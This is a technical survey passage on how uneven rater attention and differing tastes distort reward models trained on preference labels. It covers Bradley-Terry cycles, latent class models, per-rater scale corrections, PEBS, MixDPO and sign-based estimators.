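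The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compared B with C only half as often as each of the other pairs, the same choice probabilities would put A first. More labels in the original proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

A language model trained on such scores will learn to write answers like B. An answer whose merits are hard to check scores lower than a worse one whose merits are obvious, even though raters preferred the better answer more often than not when they compared the two directly.

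Defaults can also change which answer scores higher without affecting the cycle sums. Suppose each answer's format gives it a fixed bonus or penalty, and attention is the same for all pairs. The cycles then sum to zero and Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, but each score is the deliberative reward times the multiplier, plus the format bonus or penalty. If one answer is 1 point better, the multiplier is 0.5 and the other answer has a format bonus of 0.8, only 43% of raters pick the better answer.

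### A close call or a hidden difference?

When raters split almost evenly, the two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few raters notice. A consistency multiplier of 1 with a quality gap of 0.2 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a multiplier of 0.1 with a gap of 2, so the better answer wins 55% of the time in both cases. The labels determine only the product of multiplier and gap, just as they determine only the product of scale and weights, so the Bradley-Terry model fits a small gap either way.

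Xing proves that more labels would not separate the two. If defaults can take any value, every set of rewards is compatible with the same choice probabilities. Without defaults, the majorities still show which answer in each pair has the higher reward, but not by how much. In the three-answer example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would explain the labels no better than rewards of 100, 99 and 0.

Even finding out which answer is better takes many more labels when attention is low. Suppose a developer knows that the gap is 2 points and wants to learn its direction with at most a 5% risk of error. Xing's lower bound is 2 labels if the multiplier is 1 and 82 if it is 0.1. For small multipliers, a tenfold drop in attention raises the bound about a hundredfold. Without a default, raters must therefore be able to see what distinguishes the answers for the usual rule to hold that the most informative pairs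 are those on which raters split evenly.

Response times can supply some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. The speed of accumulation depends on the difference in value between the options. The chance of picking the better option depends only on speed times threshold, but response times make it possible to tell the two apart. A rater with half the speed and twice the threshold picks the better option equally often but takes four times as long on average.

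This works when everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differ arbitrarily and each rater gives only one label, the data cannot reveal them, and the paper's estimate converges to the lowest threshold in the group. Hidden flaws are also a problem, because evidence accumulates slowly both when two answers are nearly equal and when they differ in a way the rater can barely detect. Response times can show that a rater was cautious, but not which flaws she missed.

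### Votes on chatbots and judgements of angles

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Xing treated each language model as an option, excluded ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then found the scores whose differences came closest to the observed log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce.

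The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Chance alone creates some cycles, so Xing simulated votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of runs. If votes followed any single set of scores, a misfit as large as the real one would occur less than 1% of the time.

The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise, where a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. In the three-answer example, the cyclic share is around 31%. The Arena analysis does not show that the fitted scores rank any two models wrongly, although a small misfit could still reverse the order of two models with close scores.

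The votes also cannot show that attention caused the cycles, because they combine many prompts and voters, and differences in taste can produce cycles too. The evidence weakened to a p-value of 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

Consistency can be measured directly in a second dataset because its comparisons have a correct answer. In an earlier experiment by Tavares and others, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap between the bars in steps from 0 to 3. Xing estimated how much each step raised a person's log-odds of choosing correctly, and the estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the least consistent person would be right 61% of the time and the most consistent 94%.

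These differences between people become differences between pairs when different people judge different pairs, as usually happens in preference labelling. A sixfold difference is just enough to reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If the least consistent person judged both pairs that include A, and the most consistent judged B against C, B would win 66.3% of its comparisons and A 66.1%. Random assignment of raters makes such an extreme pattern unlikely when each pair gets many labels, but not when each gets one.

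Response times in this experiment did vary with the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the choice carried 0.0001 bits about the size and 0.33 bits about which bar was better. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real quality. This is weak evidence for a default caused by attention, because people may have looked longer at a bar they were already about to choose.

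Xing concludes that response times give a developer enough information to tell a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to resolve, but the experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. Both bars were in plain view, and the task included nothing like a false statement in the middle of a fluent answer. A rater who overlooks such a statement may take just as long as she would with two equally good answers.

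### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to help find the best one. It does not need to predict choice probabilities. Stretching or compressing the scores changes those probabilities but not which answer scores highest. On this view, much of the distortion from uneven consistency is harmless, since noise mostly affects the distances between scores.

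Their argument assumes that a rater's chance of being right depends only on the true gap between the answers and rises with that gap. The three-answer example violates this assumption, because raters are right 60% of the time when the gap is 2 but 88% of the time when it is 1.

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry: a classifier that learns to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the answer's score. They compared the methods in over 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, using existing reward models as the raters. They then used each new reward model to select the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally selected better answers than Bradley-Terry did, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

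These tests provide little evidence about uneven consistency, because the simulated raters within a run all had the same scale on every pair. The classifier would not solve the three-answer problem either, because it learns how often each answer wins. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the classifier would also rank B first.

A developer who wants the right order needs a loss function that rewards it. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues counts only whether the higher-scoring answer won, so a correct prediction on a lopsided pair can't as easily make up for a wrong one on a close pair. In the three-answer example with equally common pairs, it ranks A first because that order agrees with every majority. Aouad and colleagues prove that it recovers the order of average utility if tastes are distributed symmetrically around their average. The accuracy and tone raters meet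 this condition because the two groups are equally large, so the estimator would recover the ratio of 6 to 1. It can't determine whether 6 to 1 was the right target or whether the accuracy raters were only more careful.

Ranking answers in the correct order is enough when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When a developer trains a language model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the distances between scores also matter, because they determine how much more likely each answer becomes. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training on the Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the better answer's likelihood relative to the other by about 10. After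 a transformation that flattens high scores without changing their order, the factor is 1.01.

Distances between scores matter again when a developer adds up several rewards. In another example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The sums of their Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so training favours neither. With the flattened scores, training makes the balanced answer 1.8 times as likely relative to the uneven one. If raters judge harmlessness less consistently than helpfulness, its scores shrink, and the sum can favour a different answer even if each reward model ranks the answers correctly.

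Scores that are too close together also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking can teach a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives the language model's likely answers nearly the same score. A less accurate reward model that scores those answers further apart can teach the language model faster. Developers often rescale rewards before training, which corrects the spacing if scores are equally compressed on every prompt. If scores are compressed only on the prompts that raters found hard, a single rescaling leaves those prompts with little influence on the language model.

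The argument about order also doesn't help when most raters are wrong. In the example with the format bonus, 57% of raters pick the worse answer, so a method that recovers the majority's order perfectly will rank that answer first.

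## Can latent class models recover ignored attributes from preference labels?

A latent class model could in principle estimate how many raters ignored an attribute of AI answers, as it does for attributes of medicines. It needs several labels from each rater and answers scored on a short list of attributes that vary separately. No public dataset clearly meets all these conditions, and searches up to December 2026 found no study that fits non-attendance classes to labels on AI answers. The closest studies sort simulated raters into types or estimate how individual raters weight features of answers.

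### What the model needs

Health surveys come with a list of attributes, but someone has to write one for AI answers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers with their reward model scores and asked which qualities might explain the difference. The resulting list includes appropriateness and engagement. This method could easily miss attributes that most raters ignored, because they have little effect on the scores.

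The attributes are hard to measure. Only two of Chen and colleagues' seven text-based measures for PRISM clearly tracked participants' own impressions of the attributes. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, and its standardised association with perceived factuality was 0.01. A latent class model that relied on it could classify participants as ignoring factuality when the measure had failed to capture it.

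The attributes also have to vary among the answers a rater compares. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 21 language models write sets of four answers to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. A rater who never sees such an answer can't reveal whether she cares about tradition. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

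Attributes that vary together also make it harder to estimate each one's weight. In PRISM, participants' average impressions of the 21 models on the seven attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92. Individual answers probably differ in more ways than these averages do, but if two of their attributes were that strongly correlated, estimating the weights would take about 6.5 times as many labels as with independent attributes.

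Finally, the list of attributes has to be short, because each one doubles the number of classes. Seven attributes make 128 classes, twelve make 4,096, and the 32 features that Movva and colleagues learned from the data would make over four billion. Hole's version of the model has only one attendance probability per attribute, but the program still has to sum the likelihood over every class for every rater. This is feasible for about a dozen attributes, since Vij and Krueger fitted 2,048 classes, but not for the thousands of unnamed features inside a reward model.

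### Datasets with rater identifiers

At least three public datasets record which rater gave each label.

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 in Chen and colleagues' analysis | About six choices among up to four answers, plus about 13 between two |
| MultiPref | 227 | About 136, without ties |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, 233,319 comparisons in total | Many conversations each |

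*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and the participant's profile. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants kept talking to the model they had rated highest and scored two more of its answers at each later turn. With these later pairs, the number of choices per participant falls within the range used in health surveys, which asked for four to 34, but the two answers in each pair may differ little because they come from the same model.

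The number of labels limits how much an analyst can learn about one rater. If the attributes are independent and their differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a rater's weight is at least $2/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons. With MultiPref's 136 labels, the minimum is 0.17, so a weight of 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero, but with 13 labels the minimum is 0.55 and the same weight could be due to chance.

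Chen and colleagues estimated each PRISM participant's weights twice, from random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Correlations were similarly low in simulations where participants differed as much as the real ones appeared to, so the result does not mean that raters are alike. Across the whole sample, lasting differences between participants were detectable in the weights on five of twelve features. A latent class model might likewise estimate the share of raters who ignore an attribute without reliably identifying them. That share is often enough to correct a pooled reward model.

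The most suitable existing data may come from a survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran before they collected Community Alignment. They showed 15,000 people 20 prompts each, with four answers per prompt. They chose three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of one dimension of values, such as secular versus traditional, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers controlled the attribute, as in a discrete choice experiment.

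The survey summarised each person by an average position, so someone who always picks the middle answer gets the same score as someone who picks the two ends equally often. A latent class model fitted to the individual choices could separate these people, and might show that the person who picks both ends is ignoring the dimension. However, each prompt varied only one dimension, so the survey provides little evidence about trade-offs between dimensions, and it did not vary accuracy.

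### Why one label per rater is not enough

Suppose every pair of answers differs only in accuracy, and raters who check it pick the better answer 88% of the time. In one population, half the raters always check and the other half never do. In another, all raters are alike and each checks in a random half of her comparisons. A single label favours the better answer with the same probability in both populations:

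$$\tfrac12\times0.88+\tfrac12\times0.50=0.69.$$

The same is true of any other pair of answers, whatever the gap in accuracy. If each rater gives only one label, no amount of data could distinguish a group in which some raters never check accuracy from one in which every rater sometimes does.

Two labels from each rater can separate them. Both labels favour the better answer with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(0.88^2+0.50^2)=0.51$$

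in the first population and $0.69^2=0.48$ in the second. Counting also the cases in which both labels are wrong, a rater agrees with herself 64% of the time in the first population and 57% in the second. If the overall rate of 69% is already known, about 360 raters with two labels each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version. If one answer is coded as +1 and the other as −1, the covariance between two labels that the same rater gives to the same pair equals the variance of raters' average labels. This variance measures how much raters persistently disagree with each other. In the example, it is 0.14 for the first population and zero for the second. Anonymous single labels determine only the overall average.

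The result assumes that a rater's two labels are independent given her stable preference, so raters who remember their first choice would seem to disagree with each other more than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on data simulated from their own model. The covariance for one pair also doesn't show which attribute the raters disagree about. Identifying the attribute requires the same person to label pairs that differ in different ways.

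### Two answers or three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give the best-known result on this problem in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and show that if each rater gives only one label comparing two answers, the labels do not determine how the weights are distributed across raters, even with infinitely many raters.

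The proof is a single counterexample. Suppose half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Their preferences cancel out, so each answer in every pair wins 50% of the time, as if everyone were guessing.

Adding a third answer makes it possible to distinguish a mix of raters with opposite preferences about length from raters who guess. Suppose three answers have lengths of 0, 1 and 2, and raters' weights on length are either 2 or −2. Raters who like length pick the longest answer 87% of the time, the middle one 12% and the shortest 2%, and the other raters do the reverse. Both groups therefore pick the middle answer 12% of the time, while raters who guess would pick it 33% of the time.

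For the general result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Fox and others published in 2012. It shows that one choice among three or more options per person is enough to determine the distribution of weights under certain conditions, three of which could fail for AI answers:

- The weights must not have too many extreme values. This rules out strictly lexicographic raters, whom no finite weights describe.
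- The features must be able to vary in every direction, including by small amounts.
- The weights must be unrelated to the answers people see. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their tastes probably influenced the answers they got.

Showing each rater a third answer also doesn't help distinguish the two populations described earlier, one in which half the raters always check accuracy and the other half never do, and one in which every rater checks half the time. If each rater makes only one choice, the choice probabilities are the same in both populations, however many answers each rater sees. Such data can at best show how weights are distributed across choices, not whether each rater keeps the same weights from one choice to the next.

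The assumption that each rater gives only one label is easy to miss. The paper's abstract says more broadly that binary comparisons are insufficient with "finite user data", and Raheja and Pochhi repeat the result without the assumption and credit it to other researchers. But the counterexample fails if each rater labels the same pair twice. If the answers differ in length by 1, raters with weights of 2 or −2 repeat their choice 79% of the time, while raters who guess repeat theirs 50% of the time.

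Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied comparisons determine one person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. That rules out recovering a person's weights on the thousands of features in a reward model, but not on a list of seven attributes.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a model can't adapt to a new rater from binary labels, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers only a one-layer transformer that applies a fixed linear formula to a summary of the rater's labels. If the features vary enough, that summary determines the rater's weights, but recovering them takes a nonlinear formula, so the obstacle is the architecture rather than the labels.

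*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous labels do not determine even the average reward across raters. Recovering the average of raters' weights, one possible target for a reward model, therefore requires more information or stronger assumptions.

### Sorting raters into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method for finding types of raters, called expectation-maximization direct preference optimization (EM-DPO). It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each type, and repeats two steps. The first estimates the probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$ from all her choices $c_{i1},\dots,c_{iT}$:

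$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_{t}P_k(c_{it})}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_{t}P_l(c_{it})},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the share of raters in type $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability of a choice according to that type's copy. The second step updates the shares and trains each copy on everyone's labels, giving rater $i$'s labels a weight of $\gamma_{ik}$. A further method then combines the copies into a single model that tries not to leave any type much worse off than the others.

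*Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and others with using the same approach in 1999 to fit Bradley-Terry models to hidden groups. Bohne and Rosenberg describe another mixture method for language models, intended for groups such as different types of investor.

EM-DPO has the same kind of likelihood as the non-attendance model, but each class is a language model instead of a list of weights. It can show which answers a type of rater prefers, but not which attributes those raters ignore.

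In the first test, 1,500 simulated people from four countries each answered 32 survey questions, based on real polling data. EM-DPO predicted 73.5% of choices correctly, averaged over the countries, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everyone and 74.0% for models trained with the countries known. Even knowing everyone's country raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over the single model.

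The second test used simulated personalities with weights on five traits. Type 1 had weights of 3, 0, 2, 0 and −2.5, type 2 had the opposite weights, and type 3 had weights of 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0. Each person made one choice from either two or three phrases. The table shows the share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |
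| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |

A third option helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but EM-DPO still performed far worse than the models that were given the types. The comparison also favours EM-DPO over the single model, because the researchers picked the best copy for each type on the same data they used to evaluate it. Every type in this test ignores at least two traits, so the simulated people resemble raters who ignore attributes, but the published results measure predictions and don't show whether the method recovered the zero weights on those traits.

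### A test with planted classes

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) tests more directly whether a model can recover hidden classes. AllotNet is a choice model for a survey about who should receive scarce humanitarian aid, in which each option is scored on seven ethical criteria. Nowak simulated a population with eight classes, each with its own weights on the criteria, and trained the model on about 93 million choices without class labels.

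The model's ranking of the criteria by overall importance matched the planned ranking exactly. Its classes matched the true ones with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Labeling each recovered class with its most common true class gives 84% of survey sessions the correct label.

These are favourable conditions. The model had the exact scores the simulated people used, had the right number of classes, and saw about 18 responses per session. It assigned people to classes using their context, such as country, decision times and how often they skipped questions, rather than their choices, and the simulation had given each class its own habits of answering and skipping. Real raters who ignore accuracy may not differ from other raters in these habits.

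Nowak is withholding the weights of each class until 2030 to avoid influencing future participants, so readers cannot tell whether any class had a weight of zero or whether the model recovered it. Nowak has not trained the model on real choices and says that only the size of the simulated data justifies the model's design.

Nowak cites practical guidance to have about 200 respondents in each subgroup. By that standard, MultiPref's 227 raters are enough for one group and PRISM's 1,396 are enough for about seven. Neither dataset is well suited to finding small classes, because MultiPref's many labels come from few raters and PRISM has few labels per rater.

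### A workable version

An analyst could still attempt a modest version with existing data. They would first choose five to eight attributes, including length and format, and score every answer on each. AI judges could do most of the scoring, but people would have to check a sample, and the analyst would have to check the answers' accuracy against sources instead of judging it from the text. The analyst would then fit non-attendance classes to the differences between the answers' scores, using one attendance probability per attribute.

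A latent class model must let the weight on an attribute vary among raters who attend to it, or it will misclassify raters with weak preferences as ignoring the attribute. In Chen and colleagues' estimates for length, for example, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between participants was 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 10% of participants have a weight within 0.05 of zero even if nobody ignores length.

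With many labels per person, as in MultiPref, the analyst could instead estimate each rater's weights separately and push small ones to exactly zero. A standard way to do this is to choose the weights $\beta_i$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{t}\log\sigma(\beta_i'\Delta x_{it})+\rho\sum_k|\beta_{ik}|,$$

where $\Delta x_{it}$ is the chosen answer's attributes minus the rejected answer's, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty on non-zero weights.

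When a rater has given few labels, this method can assign zero weight to an attribute she uses. Suppose answers differ only in accuracy, the differences are standard normal, and a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1. The estimate stays at zero unless the evidence in her labels exceeds the penalty, and each label adds about 0.21 on average. With a penalty of 5, a rater with 136 labels has about 28 units of evidence and gets a non-zero weight. A rater with the same preferences and 20 labels has about 4, so she would probably appear to ignore accuracy. Latent classes are safer when raters gave few labels, because they combine evidence from all raters.

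The analyst should first test either method on simulated labels for the same pairs of answers, with the same number of labels per rater. If 20% of the simulated raters ignore accuracy and the method's estimate is 5% or 50%, its estimate from the real labels would be unreliable.

### When the list leaves something out

Omitting an attribute from a latent class model can make raters appear to ignore another attribute that they do use. Suppose the model includes accuracy but not length, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A rater who dislikes long answers gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of −2. Each extra unit of accuracy comes with half a unit of length on average, so the two effects on her preference cancel. Her choices are then unrelated to accuracy, and the model will classify her as ignoring it.

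The opposite error can also occur. A rater who ignores accuracy and gives length a weight of 2 will seem to give accuracy a weight of about 0.7, because the answers she picks tend to be more accurate.

An unlisted attribute can distort the result even if it is unrelated to every listed one, because it makes choices look noisier. If a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1 and an unlisted quality such as humour a weight of 3, her apparent weight on accuracy falls to less than half its true value. A model that allows too little variation in weights could then place her in the class that ignores accuracy.

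PRISM's own survey would have been a poor source for the list because it left out length. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. The corresponding figure for relevance to the prompt, the strongest feature that matched a survey question, was 3.7 points.

When several people label the same answers, their agreement can show that the model is missing an attribute. If the model is right, raters in the same class should agree about a pair only as often as the listed attributes predict. Stronger agreement on particular pairs suggests that the raters are reacting to an unlisted attribute. Community Alignment has 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people labelled, which is enough for this check. 44% of its labels come with a written explanation, which might help identify the missing attribute.

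## Which corrections for differing consistency and tastes work on reward models?

If raters share the same values and differ only in consistency, a developer can correct for this by estimating a separate scale for each rater. Developers can also correct raters' scores after fitting the reward model, average over a distribution of scales, or use loss functions that assume less about noise. All these methods did better than a standard method in some tests, though mostly with simulated raters. None can represent a rater who ignores accuracy, and at least two can give raters who follow a single attribute more influence than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model does.

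### A scale for each rater

The reward-model counterpart of the heteroskedastic logit multiplies each score difference by the rater's scale. Liu, Shi and Sun trace this idea in reward learning back to 2020. Some early versions assumed the developer already knew each rater's scale. Later ones estimate it, let it differ between kinds of prompt, or predict it from the rater's background. For example, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rewards and the raters' reliability together.

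Estimation can alternate between two steps. With the scores fixed, the developer estimates each rater's scale as the single coefficient in a logistic regression of her choices on the score differences. With the scales fixed, the developer multiplies each score difference by the scale of the rater who judged it, then fits the scores as usual. This gives consistent raters more influence. When two answers are close, one label from a rater with a scale of 2 is as informative as four labels from a rater with a scale of 1.

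This corrects the ranking in the earlier four-answer example, where half the raters guessed and the ordinary model put the second-best answer first. The guessers' scales would fall to zero, and the other raters' labels would put the answers in the right order. But the developer needs enough labels from each rater to tell who is guessing.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative scales, for raters who systematically pick the worse option. Reversing the sign of every score and every scale leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone don't determine which direction is better. The method starts with all scores at zero and all raters equally trusted, which lets the majority determine the direction. In simulations with a reliable majority, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks,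 it also beat a standard method that trusts all raters equally and two methods designed for individual bad labels.

The simulated experts in these tests were accurate, noisy or adversarial. Raters who take the same shortcut are harder to correct for. If most raters judge by format, the method will learn to reward format and will treat the few who check facts as unreliable.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a rater's scale from characteristics such as age or education. This can work even with one label per rater, because the method pools information from raters with similar characteristics. It models the scale as a known function of the characteristics plus a weighted sum of other functions, and estimates the weights. The known function must not be zero everywhere, or the method could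 not separate the scale from the rewards in the data.

In their simulation, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. With 600 labels, though, the intervals averaged 1.26 in length, while the true values were between 0.25 and 0.5. The results also depended heavily on the known part of the scale. By the published formula, half the simulated raters had negative scales, and the known part alone was enough to identify them.

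Developers rarely have such a reliable guide. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' characteristics explained almost none of their inconsistency in PRISM. *PEBS* tested six demographic characteristics in the same dataset, and only gender had a detectable link to how people used the rating scale. Gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

### When a shortcut looks like consistency

Fitting a separate scale for each rater can make matters worse if some raters judge by a single attribute. In the earlier example, accuracy and format vary independently, and attentive raters value them equally. Suppose every rater labels enough pairs for the model to estimate each rater's scale precisely.

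If 20% of raters ignore accuracy and have ordinary noise, the correction helps. Their choices fit the shared scores less well, so the model treats their inattention as inconsistency and gives them about half the scale of the attentive raters. The fitted ratio of format to accuracy falls from 1.28 to 1.14, closer to the ratio of 1 that careful judgement would give. But if these raters really don't care about accuracy, the correction moves the estimate away from the average of everyone's weights, which has a ratio of 1.25.

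If the 20% instead follow format without error, the correction makes the result worse. Their choices are easy to predict from format, so the model gives them a large scale. That increases their influence and raises the weight on format, which makes their choices even easier to predict. The best fit then gives accuracy no weight, whereas the ordinary model has a ratio of 1.55. If the scales are unlimited, this happens when more than about 17% of raters follow format perfectly.

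Capping the scales, or penalizing their distance from the average, would limit the damage. Even at 10%, where accuracy still has some weight in the fit, the ratio is 1.44 with separate scales and 1.24 without them.

### Correcting scores after fitting

*PEBS* leaves the reward model as it is and corrects how its scores translate into each rater's own ratings. It uses data such as PRISM's, in which people score answers from 0 to 100. One person may give most answers between 60 and 80 while another uses the whole range. For each rater, the method fits a straight line,

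$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j\,r+b_j+\text{noise},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, the slope $\alpha_j$ shows how far the rater spreads her ratings, and the offset $b_j$ shows how generous she is.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average. The weight on her own estimate is

$$\omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

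where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of her estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, a rater's own estimate is 30, $\tau^2$ is 16 and $V_j$ is 48. Her weight is then 0.25, and her corrected slope is 15. With more ratings, $V_j$ falls and the method relies more on her own data.

On PRISM, giving each rater a separate line, pulled towards the average, reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3. Separate lines without the pull reduced it by 7.02%. The method predicted worse than a single line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

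The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. The paper proves that it had to, because rescaling scores along a line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher. If shortcuts have led the reward model to score format above accuracy, it will still do so after the correction.

Most of the improvement also comes from correcting raters' offsets, which don't affect comparisons because an offset shifts a rater's scores for both answers equally. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting the slopes as well reduced it by about one more percentage point. The average Bradley-Terry loss on new pairs fell by 5.7%, but the loss for the median pair hardly changed. The paper attributes the drop in average loss to raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel, so it should come from the slopes.

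The slope also does not measure consistency. A rater who spreads her ratings twice as widely has twice the slope, but if her errors are also twice as large, she is no more likely to prefer the better answer. In a logit model, scale corresponds to the slope divided by the size of the noise, and the method does not estimate each rater's noise separately.

The correction worked with three different reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms. It was less reliable on HelpSteer2, where it corrected for differences between prompts instead of raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, it reduced the error by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. On MultiPref, which has ordered preference labels instead of continuous ratings, it reduced the error by only 0.47%, although the paper's formula predicted 18%.

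A further experiment used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from new raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. Correcting for raters probably did not cause these gains. If the correction never changes which answer scores higher, the uncorrected reward model would have picked the same winners. The gains may come from replacing noisy human labels with a model's more consistent ones. Comparing these results with relabelling by uncorrected rewards could test this.

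### Averaging over preference strengths

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring the mixed logit into direct preference optimization. The ordinary method trains on $-\log\sigma(\kappa\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, and $\kappa$ is a fixed number, usually around 0.1. MixDPO treats $\kappa$ as random and uses the loss

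$$-\log E_\kappa\big[\sigma(\kappa\Delta)\big].$$

The program learns the distribution of $\kappa$ together with the language model. Imai and colleagues tried a lognormal distribution, for which the program averages 16 random draws, and a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula.

The main practical effect is to reduce the influence of labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned. Suppose $\Delta$ is −50, so that with $\kappa=0.1$ the model scores the rejected answer five points higher. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has a magnitude of almost 0.1. With the gamma distribution that Imai and colleagues start from, the magnitude is about 0.03. This helps if the label was a misclick, but if it came from one of the few raters who checked the facts, training gives less weight to evidence that the developer needs.

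MixDPO draws a new strength for every label, whereas an economist's mixed logit draws weights once per person. MixDPO therefore needs no rater identifiers, but it can't show whether particular raters are careless. The strength is a single positive number that multiplies the whole reward difference, so MixDPO also can't represent a rater who responds to format but ignores accuracy, or two raters with opposite tastes.

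Imai and colleagues tested the method on the English part of Community Alignment, PRISM, and Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers before and after preference training, and measured how much more probable the trained models made the answers people had preferred. They report that aggregate performance improved by 11.2 points with Pythia-2.8B, and that gains were largest where the estimated variation in strength was greatest.

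On PRISM, the method also increased the average probability margin with demographic groups weighted equally, while the average across all comparisons stayed about the same. However, margins are an imperfect measure of success because a model can increase them by moving further from its starting point, even if it ranks every pair as before.

These results come from real human labels, on which most of the other corrections haven't been tested. But the baseline was ordinary training at only one value of $\kappa$, 0.1. Another fixed value might have achieved some of the same improvement, so it's unclear how much came from modelling differences in strength.

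### Counting only which answer wins

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues counts only how often the higher-scoring answer won, without modeling the raters. This count changes in jumps, so a program can't improve it by small adjustments. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace each jump with a steep S-shaped curve and make the curve steeper as training proceeds.

The method is guaranteed to order answers by average utility only if tastes are symmetric. When two answers have the same average utility, symmetry means that for every rater who prefers the first by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so the votes split evenly. When one answer has a higher average utility, it wins a majority. The normal distributions that health economists usually choose for a mixed logit are symmetric in this way.

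The correction slows learning. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the usual square-root rate.

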